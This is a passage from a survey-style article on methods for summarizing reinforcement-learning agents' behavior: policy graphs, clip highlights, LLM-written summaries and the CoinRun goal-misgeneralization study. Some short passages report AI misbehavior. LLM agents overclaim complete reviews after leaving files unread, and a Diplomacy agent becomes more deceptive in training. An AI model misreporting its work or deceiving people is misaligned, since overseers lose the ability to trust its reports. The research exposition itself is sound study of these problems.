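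| What teachers saw during a lesson | Average efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.78% |
| The robot repeating the case just taught | 13.89% |
| Tests the teachers chose | 15.34% |
| Five fixed tests, at the corners and center of the tray | 23.54% |

Watching the robot repeat the latest lesson was hardly better than watching nothing, which fits the gridworld results. The fixed tests required no knowledge of where the robot would fail. However, teachers who watched these tests saw five attempts after every demonstration, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing more of the robot's behavior. The study also measured how well people taught, and they were not asked to compare two versions of the robot.

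The modest result for self-chosen tests matters for tools that let users choose what to test. *InterPReT* (2026), for example, describes an interface that lets people without technical training pick any starting situation and watch the agent they have taught. This is useful if they already have a particular worry, but they may not think to test the situation where the agent has become worse.

A varied set of tests is harder to design for a language model because its inputs have no simple layout to cover, like the four corners of a tray. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy while introducing errors on questions the old version answered correctly. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of these errors on multiple-choice questions and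 simpler math, while comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned worked best on harder math and code.

Researchers can also search for changes in behavior without first deciding what counts as better, an approach called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method based on a language model performed about as well as a more specialized one and typically found more abstract differences. Model diffing could reveal changes that a fixed set of tests would miss, but someone would still have to decide which were improvements.

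## Abstract policy graphs and summaries that group states

An abstract policy graph covers all the recorded states of an agent, but in less detail than a summary made of clips, which shows only a few moments in full. A program sorts the states into groups, draws each group as a node, and adds arrows that give the probability of moving from one group to another. In a graph of a self-driving car, the node for following another car closely might have one arrow to changing lanes (30%) and another to dropping back (70%). Five clips could show both maneuvers, but not how often the car chose each.

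Saulières lists nine works that use a graph to represent a policy in readable form. Five of them group states, and they differ mainly in how they form the groups. Two others convert a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, into a small state machine with a fixed action for each internal state. Sequeira and Gervasio note that such a machine can reveal cycles in the agent's behavior, but that its states are hard to interpret. Grouped states are also hard to interpret unless someone finds a way to describe the groups.

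### Mapping a game-playing network's activity

In an early version of this approach, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) grouped states by how a neural network responded to them. The researchers studied networks that played three Atari games. They recorded the activity of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, then used t-SNE to place the states on a flat map, with similar patterns of activity close together. They colored the map by features such as the number of bricks left and looked for clusters by hand.

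In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the clusters showed a two-stage plan in which the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. In Seaquest, where a submarine must collect six divers to earn a large bonus, the agent never went to the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. Clusters have an advantage over clips here, because no clip can show that an agent never does something.

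Zahavy and colleagues also had a program form the groups. The program assigned each state to the nearest group center, taking into account the states just before and after it. This favored groups the agent stayed in for a while. They considered only graphs with 15 to 25 groups, because larger ones were too cumbersome to analyze and smaller ones too simple. They removed every arrow with a probability below 10%, which makes a graph easier to read but would hide rare behavior, such as a car running one red light in 20.

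The movements between groups did contain useful information. The researchers estimated the probabilities of these movements separately for the agent's best and worst games, then stopped a new game when its movements began to look more like those in the worst games. The games they did not stop scored higher on average than the full set of test games, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man.

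### Splitting states into groups

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph and a program that forms and describes the groups without human help. The program takes the agent's policy, the agent's estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state, and a record of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The record can come from training, because the program discards transitions in which the finished policy would choose a different action. The agent must always take the same action in the same state, and the features used to split the groups must have yes-or-no values.

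The paper's test environment, PrereqWorld, imitates a factory in which making one item uses up others. The items in the paper are numbered, but this example uses names. A table requires a top and a board, and a top requires a board. An agent that starts with nothing makes a board, a top, another board and then the table. It can also make a shelf, which is not needed for the table. Every step except the last has a reward of −1.

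The program builds the graph as follows:

1. It sorts the states by the agent's action. One group contains all the states in which the agent makes a board.
2. It calculates how much each feature matters within each group. With f as the feature,
   I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁),
   where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values V(s) of those states.
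3. It finds the feature with the largest importance in any group, ignoring the sign, and splits that group in two. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold.
4. It counts the transitions. The probability on an arrow is the share of the first group's transitions that lead to the second group.

The board-making group has four states, in which the agent has nothing, a top, a shelf, or both. Their values are −3, −1, −3 and −1. For having a top, the formula gives (−3 + 1) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −1, so the importance is 1. For having a shelf, it gives 0, because the average value is −2 with or without one. With a threshold of 0.5, the program splits the group by whether the agent has a top and ignores the shelf.

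The features used in the splits then describe the node. In an example with eight items, one node covered all 32 states in which the agent had the two parts it needed for the final product, whatever else it had.

Topin and Veloso interpret the importance as the expected change in value when a feature switches from no to yes. They set the threshold at the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. But the formula multiplies the change in value by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group's states that have the feature. This factor is never more than 0.5, so the importance is at most half of the change, and far less for a rare feature. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1% of a group's states and lowers their value by 10. The importance is 10 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.995, which is below the threshold of 1, so the program would not separate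 those states from the others.

States with equal values can also belong to different plans. A car ten minutes from home and a car ten minutes from work might both be driving straight ahead with the same expected reward, then turn in opposite directions at the next junction. The program would have no basis for separating them. Topin and Veloso chose this measure because most trained agents already have a value function, and they say other measures could replace it.

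### Reading the graph as a prediction

To predict what the agent will do, a viewer finds the node for the current state, reads the action, and follows the arrows. Suppose a board has a 20% chance of surviving when the agent uses it to make a top. The node for making a top then has a 20% arrow to making the table and an 80% arrow to making another board. To predict several steps ahead, the viewer multiplies the probabilities along a path.

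Finding the first node can be difficult. The program begins by sorting states by action, so a state's group depends on the agent's action as well as on the features in the description. Two nodes could both describe a car with another car ahead, one for braking and the other for accelerating. A program can run the policy to find out which action the agent would take, but a person with only the graph cannot. The graph is therefore better for predicting what follows a known action than for predicting the action itself.

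Topin and Veloso tested their program on randomly generated versions of PrereqWorld, 100 for each result. A version with 15 items has 32,768 states. With transitions from only 10% of the states where the task was unfinished, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With transitions from 80% of those states, it was correct 98.7% of the time. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same result, but when chance was involved, they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

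The graphs also stayed small across environments with between 32 and more than a billion states. Each extra item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. The worst-case running time is proportional to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features.

PrereqWorld is a favorable test, though, because many of its states are interchangeable by design and the researchers calculated the values until they stopped changing, rather than estimating them with a neural network. A network's errors could make similar states look different or different states look similar. The paper also reports no results from human participants.

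### CAPS and its labels

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) produces graphs designed for people with no technical training. It also works with agents that choose actions at random and with non-binary features, such as speed.

The user first writes simple statements that might be true of a state, such as "the car is moving fast." The program records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behavior. To group the recorded states, it adds artificial states spread evenly over the possible values and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. Regions where recorded states are dense become groups. Cutting the tree closer to its root merges these into fewer, larger groups.

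The program chooses where to cut the tree by minimizing

value error + average action entropy + α × number of groups.

The value error is low if the arrows between groups are consistent with the agent's estimates of future reward. The action entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a group. The constant α sets the penalty for a larger graph.

CAPS labels a group of states with statements that are true of more than a chosen share of those states. It joins two statements with "and" if they tend to be true together, and with "or" otherwise. An earlier method used only statements that were true of every state in a group, and sometimes found none. CAPS avoids empty labels, but its labels can be false for some states in the group. If the cutoff is 20% and a pedestrian is present in 5% of a group's states, the label will not mention pedestrians.

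CAPS also outlines the most critical groups in red. For agents that choose actions probabilistically, these are the 10% of groups with the lowest average entropy in the agent's action probabilities. Averaging can hide critical states, since two states in which the car must brake have little effect on a group with 98 states in which the choice hardly matters. It can also make the graph confusing. If the agent is certain to brake in half of a group's states and certain to accelerate in the other half, the average entropy is 0, so CAPS could mark the group as critical even though its arrows make the agent look equally likely to do either.

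### What "brakes 90%" leaves out

Suppose a car visits a group of states 100 times, braking 90 times and accelerating 10 times. The graph shows a node that reads "brakes 90%," and the viewer cannot tell which states are the other 10. At least three very different drivers could produce this node:

- One brakes with a probability of 90% in every state, for no visible reason.
- One brakes at red lights and accelerates when the light turns green.
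- One brakes correctly except when a pedestrian steps out from the left, and then it always accelerates.

Someone who predicts that the car will brake is right 90% of the time with any of the three drivers, but with the third, all the errors occur when a pedestrian is in danger. McCalmon and colleagues measured their graphs by fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match those given by the graph. Fidelity would be the same for all three drivers. CAPS matched or beat the two older methods on fidelity in every environment except a simple grid.

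A larger graph might separate the 10 states, but the CAPS formula rewards this only slightly. The group's action entropy is about 0.33. If the graph has 19 other groups and the agent acts consistently in all of them, the average entropy is only 0.016. Separating the states can therefore reduce this term by at most 0.016, while every extra group adds to the penalty. Topin and Veloso's program would put the 10 states in a different node from the start because it sorts by action. But it might describe both nodes with the same features, in which case the viewer would still not know when the car accelerates.

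The problem also appears in a published graph of a blackjack agent, from *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), which extends CAPS. In one node, the agent has a hand of 16 or less and always takes another card. In two others, it has less than 19 against a strong dealer and usually stops, but sometimes takes a card. A person learning from the graph would want to know which of those hands lead the agent to take a card.

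### Paths the agent never takes

Multiplying probabilities along a path relies on the Markov assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. Grouping states can make this assumption false even if the probability on every arrow is accurate.

Suppose the program had left all the table-making agent's board-making states in one group. Each time the agent starts with nothing and builds a table, it enters this group twice. It makes a top after the first board and the table after the second, so the graph has two arrows of 50%. A viewer who follows them will conclude that the agent goes directly from its first board to the table half the time. It never does, because it has no top yet. The graph also implies a 25% chance that the agent will make two tops before it makes a table. The agent's next step depends on whether it entered the group from the start or after making a top, and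 the node does not record this.

Zahavy and colleagues had the same problem with an agent that fetched a ball in a maze and brought it back. The routes out and back overlapped, so grouping states by position mixed the two trips. They solved this by giving states in which the agent had the ball mirror-image coordinates, as if it returned through a second maze. This worked because they already knew that having the ball mattered. They warn that when a group contains states with different continuations, the agent will seem to choose between them at random.

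*RewardFlow* (2026), a method for training agents, merges identical states from separate runs so that a path can continue from one run into another, and it passes credit back from successful endings. Knowing that a state could lead to success helps with training, but a path assembled from two different runs may mislead a viewer who wants to know what the agent will actually do.

### The Mountain Car study

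McCalmon and colleagues tested their graphs with Mountain Car, a task in which a car must get out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so it must first build up speed by going back and forth. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a picture of the car and one type of graph. They chose the node that matched the picture, learned the right answer, and then chose the car's next action.

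| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took the longest.

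People without a graph did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions, and people with Topin and Veloso's graph did no better than guessing. The researchers chose this task because the right actions are counterintuitive, and they picked the three test pictures by hand. A graph could therefore raise the score substantially just by making people doubt their first idea.

The comparison mainly tests how the nodes are labeled. CAPS nodes had descriptions in words, Zahavy and colleagues' had pictures, and Topin and Veloso's had neither, although their program can list the features that define each group. Only one of 39 people found the right node in Topin and Veloso's graph. The study shows that people can't use a graph if they can't find the current situation in it. It did not test whether CAPS groups states better, because no participants saw a CAPS graph without descriptions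 or an older graph with them.

Liu and colleagues later added the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure to each node, and let people ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. Of the 44 people who tried this with Mountain Car, 97.7% correctly read the agent's action in a given node and 79.5% gave the right number of steps. Confidence rose for 47.7% and fell for 18.2%. Among those whose confidence rose, 95.2% gave the right number of steps, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence fell. The study had no comparison group without the new information, so it cannot show how much that information helped.

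### Teams of agents

Grouping states is harder when several agents work together, each with its own policy. In a decentralized team of rescue robots, each robot sees only what is nearby, and there is no shared clock. A separate graph for each robot will not show which robots cooperate or whether one has to wait for another.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarizes such a team with a Hasse diagram, a graph of which tasks come before others. Each node is a task labeled with the agents that completed it. The program goes through each agent's tasks in order, adds a node for any new task, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. It then removes arrows that the others already imply. If robot 1 clears the stairs and then helps with a rescue, while robot 2 fights a fire and then helps with the same rescue, the diagram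 has arrows from the stairs and the fire to the rescue. No arrow connects the stairs and the fire, because the record does not show which came first.

The researchers compared these diagrams with separate graphs for each agent, which they adapted from CAPS. The table lists the largest team they tested in each of four simulated environments.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs |
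| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse delivery | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Opening doors for others | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

This comparison favors the diagrams because each one covers a single run, while the separate graphs cover 100. In the search-and-rescue environment, each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram. Showing them all would take about 800 nodes, more than the separate graphs have. Boggess and colleagues point out that these diagrams had only six distinct arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe different plans.

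In their first user study, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. They got an average of 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries as more complete but not significantly better in any of the other six respects, including understanding and trust. The program had turned the diagrams into tables of assignments and written rules about order, so participants did not see the diagrams themselves. It also showed the three most frequent plans with their probabilities.

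The separate graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, and Boggess and colleagues warn that these sequences may not belong to the same plan. Suppose two robots each fight the fire in four runs out of ten, but never in the same run. Each robot clears the stairs in three of its other runs and rescues a victim in the remaining three. Fighting the fire is the most common choice for both, so the highlighted graphs show them doing it together even though they never do.

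A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions such as "What do the agents do after this task?" The new method listed tasks that would come next and tasks that *may* come next, while the comparison method listed only the first kind. People did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question. Part of this advantage came from the test itself, because one sample question asked for every task that could come next, and the comparison method left some of those out. Marking uncertainty can leave an answer with little content. For the largest warehouse team, the explanation of when agents do a task had 153 possible conditions and no definite ones.

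### Coverage against detail

A graph covers only the states in the record it is built from. CAPS uses fewer than 500 steps, while HIGHLIGHTS searched 50 whole games for its clips. A record as short as the one CAPS uses will almost certainly miss a rare event, such as a child running in front of a car, and grouping the states differently cannot add it. A longer record that includes the event helps only if the event gets its own node.

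A graph gives the frequencies of common behavior, which clips lack. But a clip shows the distance to the next car and when the driver brakes, which a label such as "following closely" leaves out. None of these user studies compared graphs with clips, so they do not show which helps people more.

A designer could combine graphs and clips by attaching a clip of each action to every node where the agent's actions vary. In the node that reads "brakes 90%," a clip of the car accelerating might show a light turning green or a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the 10 states where the car accelerates include both situations, the viewer would need to see more than one clip.

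## SySLLM and summaries written in words

A sentence can state a pattern that viewers would have to piece together from clips and graphs, for example that a car brakes at red lights but accelerates when a pedestrian steps out from the left. SySLLM, developed by Admoni and colleagues, uses a language model to write such sentences from a log of an agent's behavior. This saves readers from having to find the patterns themselves, but they have to trust that the ones the language model describes are real.

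### How SySLLM writes a summary

Most of the agents came from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. In the game called Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and open a door. SySLLM works as follows:

1. It runs the agent for a number of episodes, or complete games. Each MiniGrid agent played 50.
2. Two programs called captioners turn each step into text. One describes what the agent can see, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left. The other names the action, such as "move forward." Both follow rules that the researchers wrote.
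3. It stores the captions in a log, along with the episode number, the step number and the total reward so far.
4. It gives a language model, gpt-4-turbo, the log, a description of the game and a list of things to look for. The model writes ten summaries.
5. It selects one of the ten.

If the log is too long for the language model to read at once, SySLLM divides it into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries. The researchers needed this for Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. However, a rare event can be left out in either round of summarizing. For example, if a car runs a single red light and the summary of that part doesn't mention it, the final summary can't include it.

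To choose among the ten summaries, SySLLM converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It averages the lists and measures each summary's distance from the average:

c = (1/K) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ),  dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖,

where Tᵢ is a summary, φ(Tᵢ) is its embedding and K is the number of summaries. It then selects the fifth closest of the ten. Admoni and colleagues explain that summaries near the average tend to make general statements, while distant ones include more details of particular situations. They wanted a compromise.

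This step does not compare the summaries with the log. If all ten contain the same mistake, so will the one that SySLLM selects.

### Errors in a published summary

Admoni and colleagues published the full summary of their best Unlock agent. It correctly describes the agent as heading for the key and then the door, and as usually needing 15 to 25 steps. Other statements are doubtful:

- It refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers report logging 50. The language model may have confused this with the limit of 70 steps, which was in its instructions.
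- It describes the agent as having a limited range of vision and needing to approach distant objects to detect them. According to the researchers, this agent could see everything within 180 degrees in front of it. The instructions had told the language model to work out the agent's field of vision and warned that it might be partial.
- It reports no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. In 500 test episodes, the agent failed to open the door 7% of the time, so a log of 50 would probably contain a few failures. The summary mentions none.

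The instructions also stated that the goal was to open the door, so the language model did not have to discover it. Stating the goal could be a problem if an agent has learned to pursue a different one.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found an error of this kind when GPT-4 explained single actions of simulated rescue robots. Some robots cleared rubble and helped victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers tested moments when both kinds of robot would make the same move. Although GPT-4 had samples of each robot's behavior, it tended to assume that the robots were rescuing rather than exploring. It identified the strategy correctly in 60% of cases for the robots that rescued immediately and in none for the robots that explored first.

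Zhang and colleagues then trained a decision tree to imitate each robot and gave GPT-4 the rules the tree used for the action being explained. This raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90% for both kinds of robot, although each figure comes from only 20 explanations.

Captions can also hide behavior. If a caption mentions a car ahead but not how far away it is, a language model can't tell from the log that the agent tailgates. MiniGrid is simple enough for a rule to list every object in view. For a robot with a camera, another AI model would probably have to write the captions, and it could add its own errors.

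### How the experts judged the summaries

Six graduate students who train reinforcement learning agents evaluated the summaries of eight agents, with three students for each agent. The students watched a video of about 120 seconds and wrote their own summary, following instructions similar to those given to the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into separate claims and compared them, giving one point for a full match and half a point for a partial one.

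Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM also made. If an expert made four claims and SySLLM's summary fully matched two and partly matched one, its recall was 2.5/4, or 0.625. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts supported. When SySLLM made a claim that an expert had not made, the expert decided whether it was right.

Mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839, but the experts disagreed somewhat. For the best Unlock agent, recall was 0.500 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's.

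A precision of 0.839 means that about one in six of SySLLM's claims was not judged correct. One claim was that an agent crossing a room with walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." All the experts who judged this claim rejected it. The agent had no action to check for walls. If the captions kept mentioning nearby walls, the language model may have treated the captioner's description as the agent's behavior.

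The scores measure whether SySLLM and the experts agreed, which is weaker than showing that a summary is faithful to the policy. From two minutes of video, experts cannot confirm that an agent does something consistently across 50 episodes, or tell what it would do in a situation that appears in neither the video nor the log. It is also easier to agree with a plausible claim than to come up with it independently.

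One agent played Crafter by choosing every action at random. Its summary included a point headed "Predictable Behavior," although only the agent's lack of progress was predictable. The summary still received the highest precision of all, 0.929.

### What readers preferred and what they learned

Admoni and colleagues then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied clips of important moments. They recruited 200 people and kept 192 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The study used three agents that played Unlock:

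| Agent | Opened the door | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed, with a wide view | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted, with a 3 × 3 view | 77% | 44 |
| Random | 0% | 70 |

In the first task, participants watched one of the two trained agents for two minutes, then saw a text summary and a video summary of it. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, which included clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it overall. Watching the agent first may have favored the text, because participants then had less to gain from more video.

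In the second task, participants saw either texts or clips and matched each summary to one of three short videos, each showing a different agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than people who watched clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

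The matching task was also fairly easy, because an agent that wanders until time runs out behaves very differently from one that opens the door in 20 steps. The study did not test whether either kind of summary can distinguish agents that behave more alike.

Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One had noticed the agent turning at odd places and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the log contained only what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it received, so any reason in the summary was the language model's guess. Another participant thought the text revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using," including a rule to turn right at walls. The agent was a neural network and contained no such line of code. A third called the text objective and their own interpretation of the video subjective, although the text was also an interpretation.

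Zhang and colleagues found a clearer gap between preference and accuracy. Their 29 participants predicted a robot's next move far more accurately with explanations based on the decision tree than with explanations based on samples of behavior (odds ratio 14), but did not significantly prefer the decision-tree explanations. Participants also could not reliably detect false statements. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but liked it at least as much as the accurate one.

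### Newer models and the logs of language-model agents

The language model in SySLLM is now several generations old. In 2026, researchers applied newer models to the logs of agents that are themselves language models, which is a harder problem. These agents can describe their own work, but their descriptions are often misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

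Another language model can read the log instead. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game, then each batch of 36 games. Claude Opus 4.5 used these summaries to produce 14 claims about how the agent had changed during training, including that it had become more deceptive.

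Three experts gave the claims an average helpfulness rating of 0.90 out of 1. Yan and colleagues then tested whether each claim helped a judge tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Only three of the 14 claims significantly helped AI judges. When people tried six of the claims, one raised their accuracy by 41 percentage points, while the other five lowered it by 15 to 48 points.

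These figures are rough because the study collected only 277 answers for 18 claims, including 12 produced by a different method. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long, less than a page, so a claim about strategy could be true of whole games and still mislead someone applying it to a few sentences. Claims about narrower habits, such as adopting the persona of Napoleon, were easier for AI judges to use.

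### Checking claims against the log

A program can often test written claims, an advantage that these studies did not fully use. *BXRL* (2026) defines a measure of behavior as any function that assigns a number to a policy. To test the claim that a car keeps its distance, the number could be the share of driving time it spends at least two seconds behind the car ahead. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert a language model's explanations into explicit rules so they can evaluate the explanations numerically.

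*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.6 and includes this kind of checking. Some copies of the model read a sample of logs and propose claims. Others test each claim against every log, and the report includes only confirmed claims, with a count of how often each pattern occurred. In one example, an agent answered expert-level academic questions. It had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers, and in 94 of those its code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics.

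The researchers compared these reports with those of a simpler system that used the same model but did not retest each claim against all the logs. Twelve experts rated the individual findings almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The reports differed much more in use. Software engineers received one report or the other and had an hour and a half to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets:

| Report | Engineers | Success on new tasks |
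| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original agent) | – | 27.0% |
| Simpler system | 6 | 43.2% |
| Insights Generator | 6 | 57.4% |

The difference between the two reports was significant (p = 0.016). But everyone in a group received the same report, so the experiment compared two particular reports and did not measure how much report quality varies between runs. On a second set of longer professional tasks, the success rates were 20.5% with Insights Generator and 18.4% with the simpler system (p = 0.053), compared with 19.4% for the original agent.

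## CoinRun and what shown examples cannot settle

Checking a claim against a log can show that it is true of the recorded behavior, but not that it holds in situations that never came up. This limitation can matter a lot, as it did for an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the game. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

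The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new situations the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

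The agent did not ignore the coin completely. A player that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it less often. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the problem much rarer. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that came to seek the coin by continuing to learn in the altered levels, without receiving any reward information there.

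More recent work shows that 2% is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games in which a mouse looked for cheese or opened chests. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way to pursue the wrong goal is also a best way to pursue the right one. For example, when the cheese is in its usual corner, a mouse that heads for the corner also gets the cheese. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can get less reward. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough.

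### An argument about highlights from training levels

Langosco and colleagues did not test policy summaries, so the following is an inference rather than one of their findings. Viewers could not have told from highlights of the training levels whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

Suppose a viewer considers only these two explanations and starts out 95% sure that the agent wants the coin. In every training level, both goals lead to the same run to the right, so each clip is equally likely under either explanation. By Bayes' rule, the viewer should still be 95% sure after any number of these clips.

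A better selection rule would not help. HIGHLIGHTS might pick the most dangerous jumps, and machine teaching might pick the most informative run, but no run in those levels is evidence for one goal over the other. A graph or written summary made from the same games would not show which goal the agent has either. Even comparing the agent with a second one whose goal was the coin would not reveal its goal, because nothing in those levels would make the two act differently.

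The argument holds exactly only if both goals produce identical play. A real agent is imperfect, and a very observant viewer might notice that its last jump was aimed at the wall rather than the coin. But someone who knows the game's rules would have little reason to look for this.

Adding a few distinguishing levels to the training set would not help a summary much either. If 1% of levels had a moved coin, five clips from five random levels would include such a level only about 5% of the time.

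Summaries can mislead people about unshown states for four separate reasons. Many policies may fit the same clips, as in CoinRun, a rare failure may not occur in any recorded game, the agent's own errors can affect which clips the program picks, and selection hides how often things happen.

### Many policies fit the same clips

A summary is consistent with every policy that acts the same way in the states shown. If ten states are missing and the agent has three actions, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies fit the summary. Viewers choose among them by assuming, for example, that the agent treats similar states alike or has a sensible goal. These assumptions often fail even in familiar surroundings, as they did for many of Lage and colleagues' participants and for people who judged an updated agent on the board they had just corrected.

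The remedy is to change the environment so that the competing explanations predict different behavior, for example by moving the coin. A clip of the agent running past a coin it could easily reach would be more informative than any number of clips from training.

But each alteration can distinguish between only some of the explanations. Moving the coin did not show whether the agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time, so "move right" described its behavior better than "go to the wall."

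The result of one alteration may not hold for another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color in their own mazes.

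Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Testing an agent in a limited set of altered environments can therefore reveal a good deal about how it will behave in others of the same kind.

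However, the preferences depended on the agent's whole training history. After training on the second object, agents still valued features of the first, even if the second lacked them. A summary of the second stage of training might not show this, because each maze might contain only the object the agent was supposed to reach.

Someone also has to think of the right alteration. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used programs that search for levels where the agent earns much less than the best possible score, then train it on those levels. This usually worked better than standard training. The same search could supply clips for a summary, but it can find only levels the program can generate, and it needs a correct score for each one. In the game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than standard training.

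### Rare failures may never occur in the simulations

Some failures happen under ordinary conditions, but so rarely that no recorded game contains one. If an agent fails in 1% of its games, the probability that 50 games contain no failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Fifty games is a realistic sample. Amir and Amir used 50 per agent to make their highlights, and Admoni and colleagues used the same number for many of their written summaries.

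| Failure rate | Chance that 50 games show no failure | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The third row matches a real agent, a CoinRun network described in *Understanding RL Vision* that failed in about one level out of 200, even with the coin in its usual place. Fifty games without a failure are also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails in 5.8% of games still has about a 5% chance of playing 50 without failing.

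Running more games helps with this problem, though not with the moved coin, which would be missing from any number of training levels. Another option is to steer the agent into states that it seldom visits by itself. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, do this as follows:

1. The agent runs in its training environment, and the program pauses it at a random moment.
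2. A second policy takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere unusual.
3. The original policy takes over again and plays to the end.
4. The viewer watches what it does from the unusual state.

In explainable AI, as Gajcin and Dusparic explain, a counterfactual explanation usually describes how an input would have to change for a system to decide differently. A counterfactual trajectory instead shows what the agent would do if it were somewhere else. The second policy takes the agent there by ordinary moves, so the viewer sees only states that the agent could reach.

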